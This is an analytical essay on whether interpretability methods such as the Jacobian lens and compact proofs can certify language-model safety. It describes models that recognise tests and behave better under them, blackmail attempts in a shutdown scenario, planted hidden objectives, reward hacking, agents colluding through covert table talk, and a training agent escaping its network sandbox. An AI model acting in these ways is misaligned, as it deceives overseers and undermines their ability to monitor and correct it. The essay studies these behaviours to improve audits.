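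The same thing could happen with model T. It might well represent harm for other purposes, such as choosing a serious tone, and it has some direction that triggers refusal. A map that connected this representation to the refusal direction would make model T look like model H. The researchers also used only inputs that the model gets right. This common practice would make the mistake harder to notice, because it would discard the harmful requests that model T answers.

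### Several explanations of one network

Even without such artificial maps, one network can have many valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. When they started from algorithms instead, they tested only two and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

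Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match in the search that began with algorithms, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Increasing the hidden layers from two to five neurons each raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so these experiments don't show whether such models have more valid explanations or fewer.

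Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise be content with several explanations.

For an auditor, what counts as an explanation depends on where the candidates make different predictions. "The model detects harm" and "the model detects tests" are both valid explanations of model T on the test prompts, but they make opposite predictions about a harmful work email, so the auditor has to find out which is right. If two explanations predict the same response to every input, either one can be used to predict refusals. They may still imply that different weights matter, which is important to someone who plans to edit or retrain the model. *When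 Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in a network each variable is represented.

### Proofs that people don't have to read

An auditor who cares only about what the model does could ask for a guarantee instead of a description. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how knowledge of a network's mechanism can make such a guarantee cheaper. They aim to prove that a model's average score on a stated set of inputs is at least some number $b$:

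$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score of the model's output}\big] \ge b$$

The models were tiny transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends much more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1) and copies the number it attends to. The 151 models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. A shorter proof uses the known mechanism to cover many inputs at once and assumes that everything it leaves out does as much damage as possible. The table shows four of the 102 strategies:

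| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's separate pathways individually | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the head's preference for larger numbers to group inputs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the path around the head | 2 million | 28.3% |

Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism and usually gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more accurate descriptions of the model tended to give stronger guarantees. A proof can therefore be used to measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

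Small errors are the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. Suppose the part of a model that we understand favors the right answer by 5 points, and four parts that we don't understand each add or subtract 2. In the worst case they subtract 8, so the proof can't guarantee that any of the model's answers are right. Real networks have many more such parts, and Gross and colleagues found that worst-case errors multiplied quickly even when the actual errors were small.

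Writing each proof by hand was another obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the researchers obtained meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers, but the errors were too large to give a meaningful bound for the whole model.

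Features that act on the same neuron are one source of these errors. The researchers penalized such interactions during training, which raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. This should make later proofs tighter, though the researchers say the method isn't yet practical for large models.

Other methods prove narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a symbolic program on every input in a stated set. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about attention from a single input to a bounded neighborhood around it, but its bounds loosen as the dimensions increase. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proofs of model accuracy and provably correct circuits are still limited to small models.

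The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, has proposed replacing proofs with heuristic explanations. The idea comes from *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. A heuristic explanation estimates how a model behaves by treating quantities as independent unless someone has identified a connection between them. In the example above, the proof guaranteed nothing. But if the four unexplained parts add or subtract 2 independently and with equal probability, all four subtract on only one input in 16. The model gives the right answer on the rest, so its estimated accuracy is about 94%.

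Gross and colleagues suggest this approach to avoid compounding errors. A program would evaluate the explanation, so it could be very long and meaningless to people. But the estimate is no longer a guarantee. If something makes the four parts always add or subtract together, the true accuracy is 50%. An analyst who finds this connection can include it and correct the estimate, but a rare trigger that no one has found could be such a connection.

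Both approaches also need a precise definition of success, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "harmful." An auditor could use another model's verdict as the definition, but the result would then describe what that model labels harmful. The choice of inputs matters just as much, because a perfect proof about the safety test in the thought experiment would still certify model T.

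### The comparison with medicines

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that well-tested accuracy can matter more than explainability when deciding whether to trust a medical AI system. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, that lithium's effect on mood is still not fully understood, and that medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong.

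The argument also applies to language models, because explanations of a mechanism can be less reliable than direct tests. In Mahale's study, reasonable choices of method produced conflicting explanations of the same small model most of the time. A mistaken explanation of refusal could make an auditor more confident than the test results alone justify.

The results of a drug trial apply to later patients because those patients resemble the people in the trial and the drug stays the same. But language models often get inputs unlike those in any test, and some users search for requests that will get past the safeguards. Developers also update the models.

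A more basic difference is that aspirin can't respond to signs that it is in a trial. Model T resembles a drug that works only for patients enrolled in a study, and enrolling more patients wouldn't reveal the problem. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that behavioral safety measures aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing while pursuing a different goal. The medical comparison therefore supports relying on tests when new requests resemble the tested ones and the model can't tell a test from ordinary use.

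### The weakest explanation that supports each claim

How much explanation an auditor needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Weakest explanation that supports it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe on the tested inputs | None | The test results |
| It is safe on new inputs of the same kind | None | A large random sample of those inputs |
| It is safe on new kinds of input | Functional description | Correct predictions on kinds of input that the analyst didn't use to write the description |
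| Its safety doesn't depend on recognizing a test | Matched algorithm for the whole path from request to refusal | A continued match when signs of a test appear or disappear independently of harm |
| It has no hidden objective | An account of the whole model | A remainder too small to contain another objective |

Statistics are enough to estimate how often a model will fail on new inputs like those it was tested on. If it handles all of 3,000 randomly chosen requests safely, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such requests is below 0.1%. This bound doesn't hold against an attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random.

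An auditor needs some reason to think that the model will respond to the same things in new kinds of input. A functional description can provide one if it has already made correct predictions that could easily have failed. This is evidence that the model will be safe on similar requests, but a guarantee would require a formal bound over a precisely defined set of inputs.

Describing a few important neurons isn't enough to rule out that a model's refusals depend on recognizing a test. Suppose the 100 neurons in a third model detect harm, but a later component cancels the refusal when nothing suggests a test. The description would be correct, but the model would still be unsafe in ordinary use. The auditor needs to understand every step that can change the decision. It is easier to support the narrower claim that the model doesn't rely on one known sign of a test. If removing the model's representation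 of that sign leaves refusals unchanged, the model probably doesn't rely on it.

A hidden objective might have nothing to do with refusal. A model could refuse every harmful request for the right reasons and still insert flaws into the code it writes. Even a perfect description of its refusal algorithm would not reveal those flaws. A formal bound could limit how often the model inserts a particular type of flaw, but only if someone had thought to define that type precisely.

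Internal evidence may help auditors find a hidden objective, even if it can't rule one out. The crosscoder researchers report initial findings that feature interactions could help detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a particular trigger. An unusual pattern of interactions would be a reason to investigate a model further.

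## Whether unreadable mechanisms undermine assurance

Auditors eventually have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, even though nobody can read all of its mechanisms. That decision calls for assurance, meaning justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system will behave safely in stated conditions. One argument concludes that interpretability can't provide it:

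1. Assurance about untested inputs requires knowing why the model behaves safely.
2. Knowing why requires describing every important component in human terms.
3. Nobody can describe some of the important components in human terms.
4. Therefore, interpretability can't provide assurance about untested inputs.

The premises imply more than the conclusion states. If assurance requires an understanding that nobody has, no other method can provide assurance either, and anyone who accepts the argument should object to any use of the model on untested inputs. Few people would accept that, so at least one premise probably needs weakening.

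### Track records and models that recognize tests

The argument that we need to know why a model is safe starts from the limits of testing. In the earlier thought experiment, models H and T passed the same test for different reasons, and only one was safe outside that test.

A developer could answer with a track record from real use, since large developers have enough traffic to show statistically that failures are very rare. But this works only if the people or programs checking the conversations would recognize a failure, and only while users keep making similar kinds of requests. A track record also comes too late if the first failure would be catastrophic.

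Developers rely on tests before releasing a model, and models often recognize them. After interactions with two Anthropic models, the UK AI Security Institute asked each model whether it had been in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. When asked, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who only read transcripts would have concluded that the newer model recognized fewer tests. The 45.5% isn't the true rate either, since the question may lead a model to notice what it had overlooked while working.

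Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to test whether such recognition affects behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns from its inbox that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers chose 28 words and word fragments that suggest an artificial situation, and removed their directions from the model's middle layers at every token. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal:

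| | Intact model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

An auditor who treated the 180 intact runs as a random sample would have put the blackmail rate in this scenario below about 1.7%, but the rate was 7.2% with the test-related directions removed.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of recognizing the test. Sonnet 4.5 reasons in writing before it acts, and removing the direction for "fake" also makes it less likely to write "fake". It may still have recognized the test internally but behaved differently because its written reasoning lacked a sentence that would have steered it toward caution. Researchers could check this by blocking such words in the output while leaving the model's internal state unchanged. The model also refrained from blackmail in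 167 of the 180 altered runs, mostly on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognizing the test explains only part of its good behavior.

Other results are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or deleting statements about being in a test had at most small effects on the answers. Developers can also disguise their tests, which helps, but they can't assume it works completely. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues rewrote prompts from eleven sets of tests to look like ordinary use, a lens-based score for test recognition fell on all eleven, and the fall was statistically significant on eight.

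The premise is therefore too strong, but a narrower version holds. An auditor needs evidence that a model's safety doesn't depend on something that differs between tests and real use, though not a full account of why the model is safe. Behavior alone provides this evidence only if the model can't distinguish tests from real use.

### Explanations that skip the components

The best reason to want a description of every component is that a single undescribed one can overturn a conclusion about all the others. In the earlier thought experiment, a late component did this by canceling refusals when nothing suggested that the model was being tested.

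A description can be complete without covering individual components. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without describing individual molecules. Likewise, the neurons in Yang and colleagues' study looked unrelated to toxicity when examined one at a time, but the direction they pushed along was readable.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) applies the same idea to deliberate concealment. In its card game, one copy of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses innocent-sounding table talk to tell another copy whether the running count of the cards is negative, neutral or "hot". The researchers swapped the lens directions for "hot" and "negative" in the receiving model's state, but left the position that produced its answer unchanged. After an exact swap, the receiver read 30% of the negative hands as hot, compared with 2% without a swap. Making the swap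 a quarter stronger raised this to 57%, while equally strong swaps of random words had no such effect. The experiment therefore showed that the receiver used these concepts to decode the message, even though the researchers had not described any of the neurons that computed them.

Formal explanations need even less description. The proofs discussed earlier can cover parts of a network that nobody understands, though so far this has been done only in very small models.

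These alternatives refute the premise as stated, but an undescribed part of the model could still affect the decision. Even the exaggerated swap didn't change the reading to hot for 43% of the negative hands, so either the swap was imperfect or other parts of the state also carried the message. An auditor can describe a model at whatever level works, but still has to limit how much everything outside that description could change the decision.

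### Components that only one readout can explain

Chen and colleagues' ten lists of top tokens are the obvious evidence that some important components are hard to describe. There is also reason to expect such components in general, because training rewards a network for its outputs, and nothing in that process favors internal quantities that people have words for.

However, a readout can fail even when the component's role can be described. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues examined a part of a Claude model that promotes "am" in several scripts, an output as puzzling as those in Chen and colleagues' table. When they applied the Jacobian lens to the part's input side, they found words for love in several languages and common French words. The part apparently starts writing "amour" when the next word should be the French word for love.

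A plausible description of a component can also be wrong. The texts that most strongly activated one sparse autoencoder feature were technical passages, including ones about neutron capture and a graph algorithms conference. An analyst could reasonably have labeled the feature "technical prose", but the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature also responded to hoax science papers and to the blackmail scenario. With the feature suppressed in that scenario, the model called the situation a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50, which supports the interpretation based on the lens.

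The better readout still misses much of the computation. The same researchers used the lens to trace how Sonnet 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the right order, and replacing them changed the answer accordingly. But the first addition seemed to happen entirely outside what the lens can read. The 4 never appeared as a contributor to the 21, and swapping the lens directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect. Across such traces, most of the influence on the output ran through a remainder that the lens could not read.

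Some components behind safety behaviors are unreadable only in the sense that people can't describe them yet. Nobody has shown that any of them is impossible to describe. The lack of a description now may still be a problem for an audit, because one that researchers find in five years can't support a decision to release a model today.

### Audits of models with planted problems

Auditing games measure how much an investigator can discover about a model when only part of it is readable. One group plants a problem in the model, and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues published a game in 2025 in which the problem was a hidden objective. They trained a model on claims that reward models, the programs that score responses during training, have exploitable biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these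 biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Of the four teams that investigated, the three that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the one that could only converse with the model didn't. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tested the model's behavior. The game is therefore good evidence for giving auditors that access, but weaker evidence for interpretability in particular.

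Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues later tried the Jacobian lens on this model. At the start of a response, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 tokens, even when the user had asked only for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens didn't reveal them in the model with it. But the researchers knew what to look for. Most of the other tokens were ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", so a team without that knowledge might have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

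They also examined a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, at three stages of its training. It was trained first on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, then on coding in an environment that rewarded cheating, and finally with safety training that only partly corrected the resulting misbehavior. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and forced each response to begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in all three stages, but almost never in a comparison model. The signal weakened after safety training but did not disappear.

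This could help an auditor notice a problem that safety training has hidden. But the words were already prominent when the model had only read about cheating, not practiced it. They may partly reflect a topic the documents associated with the model, so their presence doesn't show that the model intends to deceive.

Detecting something that varies from one prompt to the next is a harder test for a readout. Test recognition is difficult to study this way because researchers rarely know when a model has recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about fictional models that add a section sign (§) to their answers when they believe someone is testing them. They then trained it to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning, so that the sign labeled recognition the model did not otherwise express.

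The label seems to mean roughly what it should. When the system prompt identified the model as part of the fictional family, the sign appeared on 99.7% of the questions in one multiple-choice test. Adding that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every set of prompts in that comparison.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations with three kinds of readout: the Jacobian lens, linear probes and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table shows the AUC for the best version of each. AUC is the probability that the readout scores a randomly chosen response with the sign higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

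| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning questions | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench, a benchmark for test recognition | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers, another set for test recognition | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

None of the methods worked reliably, and even these figures probably overstate how well they worked. The lens result is the best of 22 ways of scoring the readout. On the reasoning questions, the prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a readout could do well there by detecting that word.

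The test may also be unfair to the lens. The model added its sign mostly to questions that looked like exam items, and to only 5% of the harmful requests in one standard safety benchmark. Anthropic's version of the score is based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", which suit a staged scenario better than a multiple-choice question. Its median here was only 0.531. The same kind of score reached 0.853 on transcripts from Opus 4.6, but there the researchers compared it with the output of natural-language autoencoders. Two readouts can agree because they make the same mistakes, so a label from outside the readouts is more informative.

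The same limitation affects a trial in which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the lens to an automated auditor, which judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, the auditor did about as well with the lens as with natural-language autoencoders. On a case of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, it got 4.5 points out of 10 with the lens and 10.0 with the autoencoders. But the correct answers came from earlier work with those autoencoders, so the trial measures how well the lens reproduces their results.

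### Finding a problem and certifying its absence

An investigator needs only one informative readout to find a problem. If "secretly" appears in a readout while a model writes a credit-card checker, the investigator can test the code for hidden flaws. Ordinary evidence can then confirm the problem, even if nobody understands the rest of the model.

False alarms limit this use, but they don't rule it out. When Molinari and Bettineschi read agents' states just before they replied, the readout contained a word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluding agents, and for 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions. If one agent in 100 colluded, only about 2.6% of those flagged this way would be colluders. That might be acceptable for a first filter if checking takes little effort, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that a particular agent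 colluded.

Finding nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit detects such objectives with probability $s$ and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability is

$$P(\text{objective} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10% and $s$ is 75%, a clean audit lowers the probability to 2.7%. If $s$ is only 20%, the probability falls only to 8.2%. The two audits could produce identical reports, so how much a clean result should reassure us depends on the detection rate, which researchers can measure only on problems they know about. Planted objectives may be unusually easy to find, because the training that creates them concentrates on a single theme.

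Detection can also fail when conditions change. Besides looking for single words, Molinari and Bettineschi developed a detector for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group. Without labeled examples of collusion, it reached an AUC of 0.921 on one set of scenarios, averaged over four models, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labeled examples. The method assumes that honest agents have similar roles. In another set, the roles differed (one agent was a developer and the others reviewers, for example), so honest pairs also shared concepts. With only one observation per agent as well, the AUC dropped to 0.519, barely better than guessing. Finding no collusion in those scenarios would have been almost no evidence that the agents were honest.

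Certifying that a problem is absent therefore requires a bound on what the unread parts of the model could do. For every input $x$ in a stated set, the parts that the auditor understands must favor the safe action by more than everything else could take away:

$$m_{\mathrm{read}}(x) > B_{\mathrm{unread}}(x)$$

Here $m_{\mathrm{read}}$ is the margin that the understood parts provide, and $B_{\mathrm{unread}}$ is the most that the other parts could reduce it.

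The share of variance that a readout explains cannot replace this bound. If a final state has length 10 and an unread part accounts for 1% of its squared length, that part has length 1. If the unembedding row for an unsafe token has length 5, the unread part can raise that token's logit by up to 5, which multiplies its odds against any unaffected token by almost 150. A dictionary that explained 99% of the variance could therefore miss what an auditor is looking for. The Jacobian lens explains far less of the variance, according to the earlier figures for the J-space.

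Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough. They point out that misbehavior that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, and that a plan might involve a concept with no single-token name. The first possibility is especially worrying for safety because the most thoroughly practiced behavior could be the hardest to detect.

### What safety cases and audit rules ask for

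A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

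Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current approach as defense in depth, in which several safeguards overlap so that one can limit the damage if another fails. The fullest account of its requirements outside the company is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The main safeguards change as more people gain access to a model:

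| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and replays records of real coding sessions to see how it behaves. Outside organizations also test the most capable models before public release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

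None of the tests in this account depends on reading a model's internal mechanisms. The closest is an assessment of monitorability, which counts a model as easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. This assessment relies on legible reasoning in text, which may not last because, as the figures for Opus 4.6 show, a model can mention tests less often while becoming better at recognizing them.

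A safety case doesn't need readable mechanisms if it relies on controls that would limit the harm from a misbehaving model. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI takes this approach during research because it doesn't yet consider alignment sufficient by itself. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours, which didn't require knowing why the agent had sent the questions.

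Controls of this kind become less effective as a model gets more freedom. Staff use it with access to the internet and the company's code, and the public uses it for tasks that nobody planned for. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, and unread mechanisms weaken that part of the argument most.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial auditing. It also discusses whether models recognize that they are being tested and whether results hold outside the tests. This evidence is broader than a set of test scores, but most of it still concerns the model's behavior.

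Government rules mostly require developers to assess and manage risks, without prescribing how well anyone must understand the model. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code calls for risk assessment, mitigation and reporting, and often for outside evaluators. It doesn't require a model's mechanisms to be readable before release. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, reports on models and input from external experts.

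Such company frameworks increasingly have legal consequences. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, and observed that new laws use the frameworks to hold companies accountable. A law that mainly holds a company to its own framework won't produce internal evidence that the company never promised in it.

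Proposed third-party audits could change what evidence reaches outsiders. OpenAI supports two California bills, SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. In November 2026 it also began admitting outside assessors to its premises. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors come from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, and evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication. Marks and colleagues' game suggests that depth of access matters at least as much as independence, since an auditor who can only converse with a model may miss what an auditor with its weights and training data would find.

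### One layer of evidence or a condition for release

Many interpretability researchers see their methods as one imperfect source of evidence among several. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call the lens a useful but incomplete addition to an auditor's tools. Barez and colleagues likewise treat mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many, and warn that partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence.

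An extra layer of assurance is less valuable if it fails in the same cases as the others. Two checks that each miss 10% of problems together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same problems. Reading transcripts and reading top tokens both rely on words, so both might miss misbehavior that involves no words. Interpretability adds most when it catches what behavioral tests miss, such as good behavior that depends on the model recognizing a test.

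The opposing view is that developers should have to show readable mechanisms before they release a powerful model. Its supporters can argue that a layered defense hides how weak each layer is, and that developers have little reason to build more readable models while unreadable ones pass every review. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, which partly supports this view. Requiring readable mechanisms would also put the burden of proof on the company that profits from the model.

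No developer could honestly meet a general form of this requirement today, though. It would either amount to a ban on large language models or encourage companies to file explanations that only look convincing. Even honest analysts could file conflicting explanations of the same model, as Mahale's study showed, and a regulator who received only one of them couldn't detect the conflict.

Companies could also train models to look better under whichever readout the rule specified. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues have already used training to change what their lens shows, though for a good purpose. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" then appeared in the lens during uninterrupted tasks, and the model behaved better. Removing those concepts undid part of the improvement on a test of deception, so the concepts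 were affecting behavior. But training aimed only at producing reassuring words might not improve behavior in the same way, and the readout alone wouldn't show the difference.

A narrower requirement seems more workable, where the internal evidence a developer must provide depends on what it claims. A developer that says its model would behave equally well outside a test should have to show how the model behaves when outside auditors suppress its recognition of the test, with controls for the side effects. It should also report how often the auditors' methods find problems that others planted without telling the auditors. A developer that can't provide this evidence could still base its case on isolation and monitoring, but it should limit the model to uses where those safeguards would work even if the model misbehaved.
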